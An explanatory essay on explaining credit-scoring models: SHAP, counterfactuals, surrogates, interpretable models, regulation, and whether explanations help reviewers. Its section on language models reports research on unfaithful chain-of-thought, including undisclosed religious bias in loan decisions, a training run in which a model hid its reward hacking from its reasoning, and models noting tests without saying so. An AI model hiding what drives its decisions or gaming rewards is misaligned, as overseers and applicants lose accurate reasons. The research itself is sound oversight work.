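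### Dividing the score among the facts

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, gives each fact a share of the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a team among players who contribute unequally. The difficulty Shapley faced is the one in the small lender's model, where a player's contribution depends on who else is already on the team. The solution is to let the players join in every possible order, note how much each adds on joining, and average:

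share of fact *i* = average, over all orders, of v(S with *i*) − v(S)

S is the set of facts that came before *i*, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the facts in S are known.

Before anything is known about the applicant with both a past default and an unstable income, the best guess is the average risk, 25 per cent. If her default is counted first, the average prediction for people with a past default is 40 per cent, so it adds 15 points. If it is counted second, after her income has already raised the prediction to 40, it raises the prediction to 65 and adds 25 points. The default's share is the average of 15 and 25, which is 20 points. Her income's share is also 20 points, and adding both shares to the initial 25 gives the full prediction of 65 per cent.

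SHAP's main attraction is that its shares add up exactly, so no part of the score is left out. But the shares take a lot of computation. Two hundred facts form more than 10⁶⁰ different sets, so programs estimate the shares from a sample or use the structure of a particular kind of model. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's objective gives Shapley values if it uses one specific set of weights and no complexity penalty. The two methods are therefore closely related, but they can still give different numbers for the same applicant.

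SHAP values add up exactly to the applicant's score, but they are easy to misread because they don't predict how the score would change if one fact changed. SHAP divides the joint effect of two facts between them. If a past default accounts for 20 of her 65 points, her score without it would be 15. Subtracting the 20 points would wrongly suggest a score of 45, which would still mean a refusal.

The shares also depend on the comparison. Each of her problems counts for 20 points when she is compared with the average applicant, but 30 when she is compared with an applicant who has neither problem and a 5 per cent risk. American lenders also have to choose a comparison when they draw up their reasons under Regulation B.

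### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, two of whom are specialists in law and ethics, proposed in 2017 to stop summarising the model and tell people what would have got them a different answer. They called this a counterfactual explanation. The program searches for an altered file *x′* that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

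The first term measures how far the black box's output for the altered file is from the desired output *y′*. The second is the distance between the altered file and the real one. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to *y′*, so it ends with a small change that achieves the desired result. To measure the distance between files, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each fact by how much that fact usually varies among applicants, then add up the results. This favours files in which only a few facts differ, which are the easiest to read.

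For the applicant with both problems, there are two equally close answers. She would get the loan if she had no past default or if she had a stable income, and either change alone would be enough. The Court of Justice suggested a similar explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Of the four kinds of explanation, this is the only one that does not approximate the model.

A counterfactual still gives only some of the changes that would reverse a decision. The nurse can't undo a past default, so only the answer about income is useful to her, but a program that looks only for the smallest change may return the one about the default. When a model uses two hundred facts, there can be thousands of small changes that reverse a refusal. She might be told that more time in her job would have been enough and never learn that moving house would have worked too. A counterfactual also holds only if everything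 else stays the same, and the bank may have a new model by the time she has spent two more years in the job.

### Why a close match can give the wrong reasons

A surrogate can match the black box on almost every applicant and still misrepresent how it makes decisions. Suppose a bank's black box refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants purely because they live in certain postcodes. Many newcomers live in those districts, and 95 of the 100 have been in their jobs for less than a year, while none of the other 900 applicants have. Suppose the engineers also leave postcodes out of the surrogate, perhaps because they assume the black box doesn't use them. The rule "refuse anyone with less than a year in the job" then matches the black box on 995 applicants, a fidelity of 99.5 per cent, but gives a false reason for all 95 refusals it appears to explain.

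More data of the same kind would not expose the error, since the two facts nearly always occur together, but an experiment would. If engineers change the file of one of the 95 to show five years in the job, leave the postcode alone and run the file again, the result is still a refusal. A surrogate therefore deserves more trust when engineers have tested it on cases where facts that usually occur together have been separated. A fidelity score from ordinary applicants is weak evidence of the model's reasons.

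Two simplified models can match every decision of the original and still explain a decision differently. Two small trees reproduce all of the toy lender's decisions. One splits applicants by past default, then checks the income of those who have defaulted. The other starts with income and checks for a past default only where income is unstable. For the applicant with a past default and steady pay, the first tree gives the explanation "she has defaulted, but her income is stable". The second gives "her income is stable" and leaves out the default. Because the trees' outputs are identical, comparing outputs cannot show which one better describes how the lender's model works. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin sees such gaps between an explanation and the model it describes as a reason to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions in the first place.

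### When the methods disagree

Four methods give different figures for how much the past default counted against the applicant with both problems. The global surrogate gives 30 points, LIME gives 40 with the weights used above, and SHAP gives 20 measured from the average applicant. Changing that one fact and rerunning the model gives 50. All four are calculated correctly, but each method measures something different.

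These differences are easy to trace with two facts, but in a large model they can change which facts appear on the officer's list at all. Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this difficulty in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They asked data scientists what they counted as disagreement, then turned the answers into measures, such as whether two explanations pick out the same top facts, rank them in the same order, and agree on whether each fact helped or hurt. Of those interviewed, 84 per cent had met the problem in their daily work, though this figure doesn't measure how often two methods disagree about a given applicant. More important for a regulator, the paper lists as future work finding a principled way to tell a reliable explanation from an unreliable one when they conflict.

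One response is to change the black box itself. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) train models for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy, so engineers can control how much the methods disagree. The loan officer would no longer get two conflicting lists, but the remaining list could still be wrong, because two methods can miss the same factor. In the postcode example, any method that isn't given the postcode will miss it. The paper treats explanations only as signals to use alongside other checks on a model.

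When several defensible explanations of a model disagree, the organisation using it can pick the one that makes the model look best. A law that requires "an explanation" without saying how to test it leaves that choice to the organisation.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A lender could also give the whole file to a large language model, which would recommend a decision and write out its reasons in ordinary prose. This newer kind of simplified account represents billions of calculations in a few hundred words, which are far more pleasant to read than a list of weights.

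Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Nobody fits this text to the model's outputs, so it has no fidelity score. The text can affect the answer that follows, but it may leave out something that affected the answer just as much. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) notes that researchers cannot easily inspect the internal process, so they usually detect unfaithful reasons through inconsistent behaviour. For instance, a model might give the same answer to two contradictory questions and argue for each answer on different grounds.

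To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers most commonly give the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint at one of the answers. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test on models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, described the hint's influence in 59 per cent of the cases where the hint changed its answer, against 7 per cent for a comparable DeepSeek model without that training. That is a large improvement, but DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still omitted the hint's influence in about two in five of these cases.

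An average like this can hide a pattern. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. Whether a model's stated reasoning mentions an influence seems to depend partly on the kind of influence, so a good score on one kind doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Unfaithful reasoning also appeared on unaltered standard test questions in the 2025 paper on reasoning "in the wild".

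In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), seven language models acted as loan officers, recruiters and university admissions officers, which is much closer to a real loan decision than answering exam questions or solving puzzles. A program had one language model propose facts that might sway a decision, such as gender or the formality of the writing. For each fact, the program made two versions of each application that differed only in that fact, and compared the decisions. A fact counted as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the deciding model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. A model that mentioned the fact only to dismiss it still counted as having cited it.

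On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, although American law forbids lenders to discriminate by religion, whether for or against minorities. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it gave as its reason for refusal that the applicant's debts were too high for the income, but in approving the other it said that good credit outweighed concern about the same ratio of debt to income. A loan officer would have found nothing odd in either explanation.

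In hiring, Arcuschin and colleagues found unstated effects of gender and race of up to about 5 points, mostly in favour of women and Black candidates, and one model favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points. These effects are small, and the models' explanations often did include the facts that influenced their decisions. The published results cover only facts that at least one model used without disclosing them. When another model showed no hidden effect for one of these facts, in 83 per cent of cases this was because its explanation cited the fact openly. All seven models date from 2025 and developers have since released stronger ones, so the percentages may not apply to newer models. The method still applies, and it would have exposed the use of the postcode. It involves changing one fact and running the case again, without relying on the explanation.

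Written reasons could make that experiment easier. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, which discusses AI agents that produce software, Lumbroso (2026) proposes that every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. If the reason for refusing a loan is written as "We would have approved this loan with debts below 35 per cent of income" rather than "Your debts are too high", a lender or an auditor can lower the debts in the file and see whether the decision changes. A language model can make up such a condition as easily as any other sentence, but Lumbroso points out that stating a condition at least makes a check possible, and a made-up one can fail it.

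### What training does to written reasons

Developers can make a model's written reasons less faithful without meaning to. In October 2026, Google disclosed in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* that it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well on a task through a shortcut that defeats its purpose) to a model's written reasoning. This happened in a small training run, separate from any model Google released.

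The figures come from a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable Google run, where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. That comparison makes it likely that pressure on the reasoning text caused the drop in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

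This was one small run about shortcuts, not loans, but it suggests how a well-meaning lender could go wrong. If staff penalized the model for mentioning postcodes in its reasons, it might leave them out and still refuse the same applicants.

Stronger models may have less need to write down their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the steps into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full account of how a neural network works, but it now puts more effort into tools that read a model's internal activity directly and can help with safety within about 18 months.

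One of those tools turns the activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first receives activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes between question and answer, and describes them in words. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and the closer they are to the originals, the higher the pair scores. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognized that it was being tested but had not written this, and other methods supported the finding.

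Like a surrogate, the readable text is scored during training on how well it stands in for something unreadable, and nothing in the training explicitly rewards a faithful description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also find that the descriptions become more informative as training continues. According to Lindsey, such tools already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

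A bank that rents a language model usually cannot see its activations and would have to ask the developer to examine them. The bank could examine them itself in several open models, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published trained versions of their tool. With either kind of model, the bank can change one line of an application and run the model on it again without the developer's help.

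## Is it better to explain a complex model or to allow only simple ones?

If the bank made its decisions with an interpretable model, the officer could read the real calculation and would need no surrogate. Such a model usually loses little accuracy on the kind of records that lenders, courts and benefit agencies keep, though a common objection is that lower accuracy would lead the bank to refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who won't. A regulator overseeing a whole model, however, may do better with a complex model and a well-chosen summary of it than with a simple model.

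### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same model in readable form, so the bank could throw the black box away. Any explanation that differs from the model is wrong somewhere, and the reader may not know where.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them after allowing for age and criminal history. It concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so effects of age and criminal history may look like effects of race in a linear model. The company keeps the formula secret,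 so outsiders could not settle the matter by reading it.

A readable model also makes it easier to use facts that are not in the file. Suppose the bank had a scorecard that started every applicant at 8 per cent, added 5 points for less than a year in the job, and added 2 points for each credit application after the first. The nurse, with four applications, would score 19. After the phone call, the officer could count the three car quotes as one application, which takes off 4 points, and remove the 5 points for a new job because she has been a nurse for eleven years. Her score would fall to 10, and the officer could defend each step to the credit committee. With a black box, the officer would know that the new facts help the nurse but not by how much. Judges face this problem with COMPAS, which leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. They have to combine the charge with the score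 themselves, and Rudin thinks many of them may not know that the score omits it.

Complex models also lead to more clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, at random, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error.

The practical points seem stronger than the logical one. An explanation that is wrong for one applicant in ten can still be useful if the officer can tell which applicants those are likely to be. But if a readable model predicts just as well, there is little reason to accept even that much error, so the choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether it does.

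### Three rules against 130 facts

Rudin also compares COMPAS with a model of only three rules, produced by a program called CORELS. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, the model and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

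CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least one case in a hundred to be included. Older programs add conditions one at a time without going back to look for the best combination, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

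This comparison is limited evidence about complexity, because COMPAS may not be very complex. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if the company published it. The three rules are good evidence that courts gain no accuracy by paying for a secret model. For complex models, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

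The evidence from credit is closer to the nurse's case. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that required entrants to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well on FICO's data, and one she built with colleagues won a prize.

Readable models can end up more accurate because people can see errors in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from trouble tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other. The team made larger gains by reading the results, finding errors in the records and trying again.

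Rudin also has a theory of why accurate simple models should be common. With a finite set of records, many different models usually predict almost equally well. The larger this group, which she calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. Under this theory, such a model is likely but not guaranteed, and the bank still has to find it. The theory also suggests that simple models will be most competitive with complex ones where chance plays a large part in the outcome, such as whether a borrower loses a job and stops paying.

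### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Later comparisons mostly support Rudin for tabular data in which each column has a clear meaning. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability after 68,500 runs. An additive model gives each fact its own curve and adds up the results. For example, an officer might see from a chart that risk falls quickly over an applicant's first two years in a job and then levels off.

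Some organisations may still lose performance if they allow only simple models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, where opaque combinations of models beat decision trees and rule lists by a limited margin. It also describes a study of real policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between performance and interpretability.

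Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much accuracy credit models lose under one mild restriction. The models were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their predictions had to move in a sensible direction, so that more debt relative to income, for example, could never lower an applicant's predicted risk. Across five public datasets, the restriction lowered AUC by between zero and about 2.9 per cent. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. The loss was typically below 0.2 per cent on large datasets, and highest on smaller ones where the restriction applied to many facts. A bank with many customers could therefore promise the nurse, with almost no loss of accuracy, that paying off debt would not count against her. But she still could not read the model,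 so these figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy a fully readable model would lose.

Simple models lose more performance when facts matter mainly in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models perform worse on such data, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. This is why the linear surrogate failed for the small lender, and adding one term for the pair of problems would fix it. But two hundred facts form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. A model can include a handful of these combinations and stay readable, but not thousands.

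Images are the hardest case for simple models, because a single pixel means nothing on its own and a short list of pixels explains nothing. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have made major gains with images. She points to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of known examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow species. These were about as accurate as the networks they came from, but success with birds is weak evidence that the method would work on medical scans. There is still good reason to want readable models in medicine, where researchers found that a network reading chest X-rays was using the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment and not the patient. Rudin says that even explaining a black-box model would have exposed this, so she concedes that explanations have some value to developers.

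Free text is probably in the same category as images. Rudin wrote in 2018, before lenders could give a language model an applicant's whole file, including letters. A scorecard cannot take a letter as input, although it can use facts that a person or another model has extracted from one.

"Interpretable model" also covers a range of methods, and a bank has to find out which suits its data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on 216 real datasets. Two methods tended to perform best at predicting a quantity. For sorting cases into two groups, such as repay and default, no ranking of the methods held across datasets, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in choosing one. Methods that search for the shortest possible model also took much longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more skill and computing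 time, but argues that avoiding flawed high-stakes decisions is worth the extra effort.

A model can also be less readable than it looks. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warns that different sets of curves can give the same predictions. If nearly everyone in certain postcodes is also new to their job, an additive model can assign the points to either fact and predict almost equally well. The chart would accurately show how the model calculates, but not which of the two facts makes people default.

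*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) sensibly recommends starting with a simple model, making it gradually more complex, and measuring the gain from each step. It cites older work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reached more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of much more complex ones.

### Regulating a model through a summary

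*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) reaches a different conclusion by asking what a regulator should do when its aims differ from a lender's. The lender wants the most accurate predictions. The regulator might also want smaller differences between ethnic groups, or more caution about borrowers who would default in a recession. The regulator cannot understand the lender's whole model and sees only a simple description of it, a global surrogate that applies a linear rule to a few facts.

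The regulator can allow only models that are as simple as the description, in which case it sees and controls everything. Or it can allow any model whose description shows the weights the regulator wants. The lender's best response is then to adjust its preferred model just enough to produce those weights and leave the rest unchanged.

The second option is better for the regulator when the gap between the two parties' preferred models is easier to describe than the regulator's own preferred model. If *f* is the model the lender prefers and *r* the one the regulator prefers, the condition is

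minₐ E[(f − r − a)²] < min_b E[(r − b)²]

E is the average over all applicants, *a* is any linear rule on the facts in the description, and *b* is any linear rule on the facts that a simple model could use. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the description misses. The right side is the accuracy that a simple model loses, measured by the regulator's standard.

Sometimes the parties agree about every individual's risk and differ only over which people matter most. A vendor might train a medical test on its own sample of patients, while the hospital cares about the patients it treats. With enough data, a flexible model can be accurate for both groups, so the vendor and the hospital have no reason to disagree. Requiring a simple model creates a conflict here, because improving its accuracy for one group can reduce its accuracy for the other, and the best compromise depends on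 whose patients count more.

### The condition in the loan example

Suppose the small lender's regulator thinks the model penalizes people too much for unstable income and wants to cut the effect of that fact by 10 percentage points. The description, or the simple model, may use only one fact.

| Applicant | Lender prefers | Regulator prefers | Any model, description covers income | Any model, description covers default | Simple model, income only | Simple model, default only |
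|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Past default only | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Unstable income only | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| Both | 65% | 55% | 55% | 60% | 30% | 35% |
| Average squared error for the regulator | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 325 | 200 |

If the description covers income, the regulator sees that unstable income adds 30 points on average. The regulator demands 20, so the lender takes 10 points off everyone with unstable income, and the regulator gets exactly the model it wanted. If the description covers past default instead, the regulator sees nothing wrong with the weight on default, because it and the lender agree on that weight. The regulator can then correct only the average score, so the lender takes 5 points off everybody and an error of 25 remains.

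Even this badly chosen description leaves far less error than a simple model, which leaves an error of 325 or 200. The simple models also lead to worse decisions. With the cut-off at 20 per cent, each refuses half of all applicants, while both parties' preferred models refuse only the quarter with both problems.

The simple model does better if the disagreement is large and the description covers the wrong variable. If the regulator wanted the income effect cut by 30 points, a description that covered past default would leave an error of 225, while a simple model based on default would leave 100. The two errors are equal at a cut of about 22 points. A description that covers income leaves no error, whatever the size of the cut.

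But the theorem compares explanation with only a narrow class of simple models, linear rules that use a few facts. Rudin would also allow rule lists, trees and curves. The rule "refuse anyone with both problems", for example, is easy to read and reproduces every decision that either party would make.

### The credit-bureau test

Blattner and colleagues tried both options on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80 per cent of the files to predict repayment over the next two years from 518 variables, and tested them on the rest. The complex models were boosted trees. The regulator wanted smaller gaps between minority and other applicants. Under every model, people were approved if their predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 per cent.

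The researchers compared two five-variable descriptions. The general one used the variables that best summarised repayment, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted one used the variables that best predicted whether someone belonged to a minority, such as the average credit limit on their cards. No model used minority status itself to score anyone.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
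|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general description | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted description | about 0 | 0.1031 |
| Five variables, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted description, the complex model had almost no approval gap and predicted better than either simple model. With the general description, its approval gap was 0.9 points, against 1.0 for the regulator's simple model, so its advantage was mainly accuracy. The paper's introduction says that a very simple model reduces the disparity "by only 1.0 percentage points", but in the results 1.0 is the gap that remains after a reduction of 3.5 points. The simple model therefore did better on fairness than the introduction suggests. For average scores, rather than approvals, the regulator's simple model had a slightly smaller gap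 than the complex model with the targeted description (3.5 points against 4.0).

In a second test, the regulator was concerned about a recession. Targeting the description made little difference, because the variables that predicted ordinary defaults also identified most of the borrowers the regulator was worried about. The error in the recession was 0.1555 with the targeted description, 0.1564 with the general one, and 0.1752 with the regulator's simple model.

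The comparison used weak simple models. A logistic regression, a standard readable method, came close to the boosted trees when it could use all 518 variables, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.867. Most of the simple models' loss therefore came from the five-variable limit rather than from giving up boosted trees. A regression on only a commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, lower than both five-variable models and equal to the complex model with the targeted description. Nobody can keep 518 weights in mind, but a simple model could use many more than five variables without using all 518. Blattner and colleagues got similar results with ten and twenty variables, still in linear models. They did not try a rule list, or an additive model with curves like the one that won a prize from FICO.

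The test is good evidence against forcing lenders to use a five-variable formula, but it provides much less evidence about the best readable model a skilled team could build.

### What the regulator has to know

The regulator can target a description only if it knows where its interests differ from the lender's. In the test it knew this because the researchers had specified both sides' aims. For the recession, they simply assumed that all of a group of 50,000 previously rejected applicants would default in bad times and none would in good times. A real regulator might suspect discrimination without knowing which facts about applicants lead to it. If it had never thought of postcodes, it would have no reason to choose a description that revealed their effect.

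The regulator also has to know what weights to demand. The theory assumes that lender and regulator have the same knowledge of the population, and in the test the researchers calculated the regulator's ideal model from the lender's data. To do this for every bank, a regulator would need data and engineers comparable to the banks' own. It also can't safely rely on a standard quality score to choose the description. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged explanations and found that two common measures, which reward conciseness, gave the damaged versions better scores.

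Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish scrutiny before training, between training and use, and after use begins. Checking results after use begins would require less foresight and could find an unexpected cluster of refusals in a few postcodes, but by then a bank would have refused those people.

### Controlling a model and judging a case

Even a perfectly targeted description is of little use to a loan officer, who needs to know how the model treated one person. In the small lender's case, the description correctly shows that unstable income adds 20 points on average. That is enough for the regulator to control the lender's policy and get exactly the model it wants. But in that model, unstable income adds nothing for people who have never defaulted and 40 points for people who have, so an officer who told any applicant that it had added 20 points would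 be wrong.

Rudin's argument is strongest when the officer's job is to correct a score using what the nurse said on the phone. In that case, the bank should use a readable model wherever the loss of accuracy is small, as it usually seems to be in credit. Blattner and colleagues do not show otherwise, because their model has no reviewer. Their result matters most where complexity brings a large gain and a regulator wants to keep that gain.

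Rudin suggests two possible rules for governments. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Someone would have to define "equally well", and a large bank might argue that the difference between 0.863 and 0.867 matters. The weaker rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. This looks like the better first step, because it would make the bank try an interpretable model and show the regulator how much accuracy the black box adds.

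Financial supervisors have begun to consider the same trade-off. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, deals with the limited explainability of complex models in banking. According to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss source on banking law, strict application of the current rules on model risk effectively prohibits the most advanced models. The institute would instead match the explanation required to the model's complexity and the importance of its use. A chatbot for bank staff would need less transparency than a system that helps decide who gets a loan.

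## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

In most experiments so far, explanations have not made people much better at telling a model's right outputs from its wrong ones. They have often made people more willing to accept both. Explanations have helped mainly when they let people check the answer itself with little effort, and a list of weighted factors seldom lets a reviewer do that for a loan decision.

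The loan officer gets an explanation on the hypothesis that a reviewer who sees the reasons for an output will accept it when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. An officer who always agrees with an accurate model will usually be right, but this does not show that the officer can tell when the model is wrong.

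### How to test the hypothesis

A test needs cases where the model is wrong, and it must count them separately from the rest. Suppose the bank's model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and an officer reviews all 100 with one of these displays:

| Display | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60 | 15 | 65 |
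| With a persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| With an informative explanation | 72 | 6 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation raises the officer's acceptance of both right and wrong outputs from 75 to 90 per cent. The officer makes nine more correct decisions because most outputs are right. Reporting only total accuracy would make the explanation look successful, even though the officer also accepts three more wrong outputs.

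*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a study in which the AI's advice was right in 75 per cent of cases. With a bare recommendation, people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice 61.8 per cent of the time. With more detailed advice and written explanations, the figure was 66.9 per cent. People were no better at distinguishing right advice from wrong, but they followed the advice more often, which improved the total because most of the advice was right.

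Loan decisions are poorly suited to testing whether people catch a model's mistakes, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers therefore tend to use tasks with known answers, such as solving puzzles or estimating what a property sold for.

Asking reviewers whether they trust an explanation does not show whether it helps them catch mistakes either. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal, with suggestions from an AI. People who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its wrong suggestions, but not more of its right ones. If a bank's officers report high trust in new explanations, they might be accepting more of the model's mistakes.

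### Visible formulas and highlighted words

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some people saw the model's formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only the price it produced. Some had a version of the model that used two facts about the apartment, and others had one that used eight. Both versions gave the same price for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

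In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary apartments they followed those estimates no more closely than people who had the eight-fact version as a black box, although following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last apartment was meant to test whether people would catch a mistake by the formula. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, regardless of whether anyone would use them. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, produced the same result.

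This result fits poorly with Rudin's case for readable models, because the formula on the screen was the model itself, not an unfaithful surrogate that could have misled people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and their later experiments support this. When 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the last experiment, with 800 people, a warning that the layout was unusual also removed the difference. A bank could easily copy either remedy. But even with these remedies, people who saw the formula were no better at correcting the model than people who saw a black box.

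The participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, but a loan officer who knows the business might notice the third bathroom without a warning. The experiments also tested only one way of using a readable model. Participants could not remove a wrong item from the formula and recalculate, as the officer could with the nurse's three car quotes.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations with a simpler aid, a percentage showing how confident the model was. Earlier studies had often found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but the model in those studies was usually much better than the people at the task, so anything that made people agree with it would have helped. This study instead used questions on which the model and the average person were about equally accurate.

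The study's 1,626 participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88 per cent of the time, which is not a significant difference.

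That flat total combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this was because most people could spot the model's mistakes about books without help, and so learned to rely on it less.

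Replacing LIME's highlights with better explanations, in which a person chose the most convincing phrase, did not significantly change the outcome. The researchers also tried a display that showed reasons for both answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often on the doubtful cases, as intended, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve.

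### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might catch more mistakes than paid volunteers, since they know which reasons make sense in their field. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

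The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without help and were right 73.0 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray that marked the areas the model had used.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
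|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
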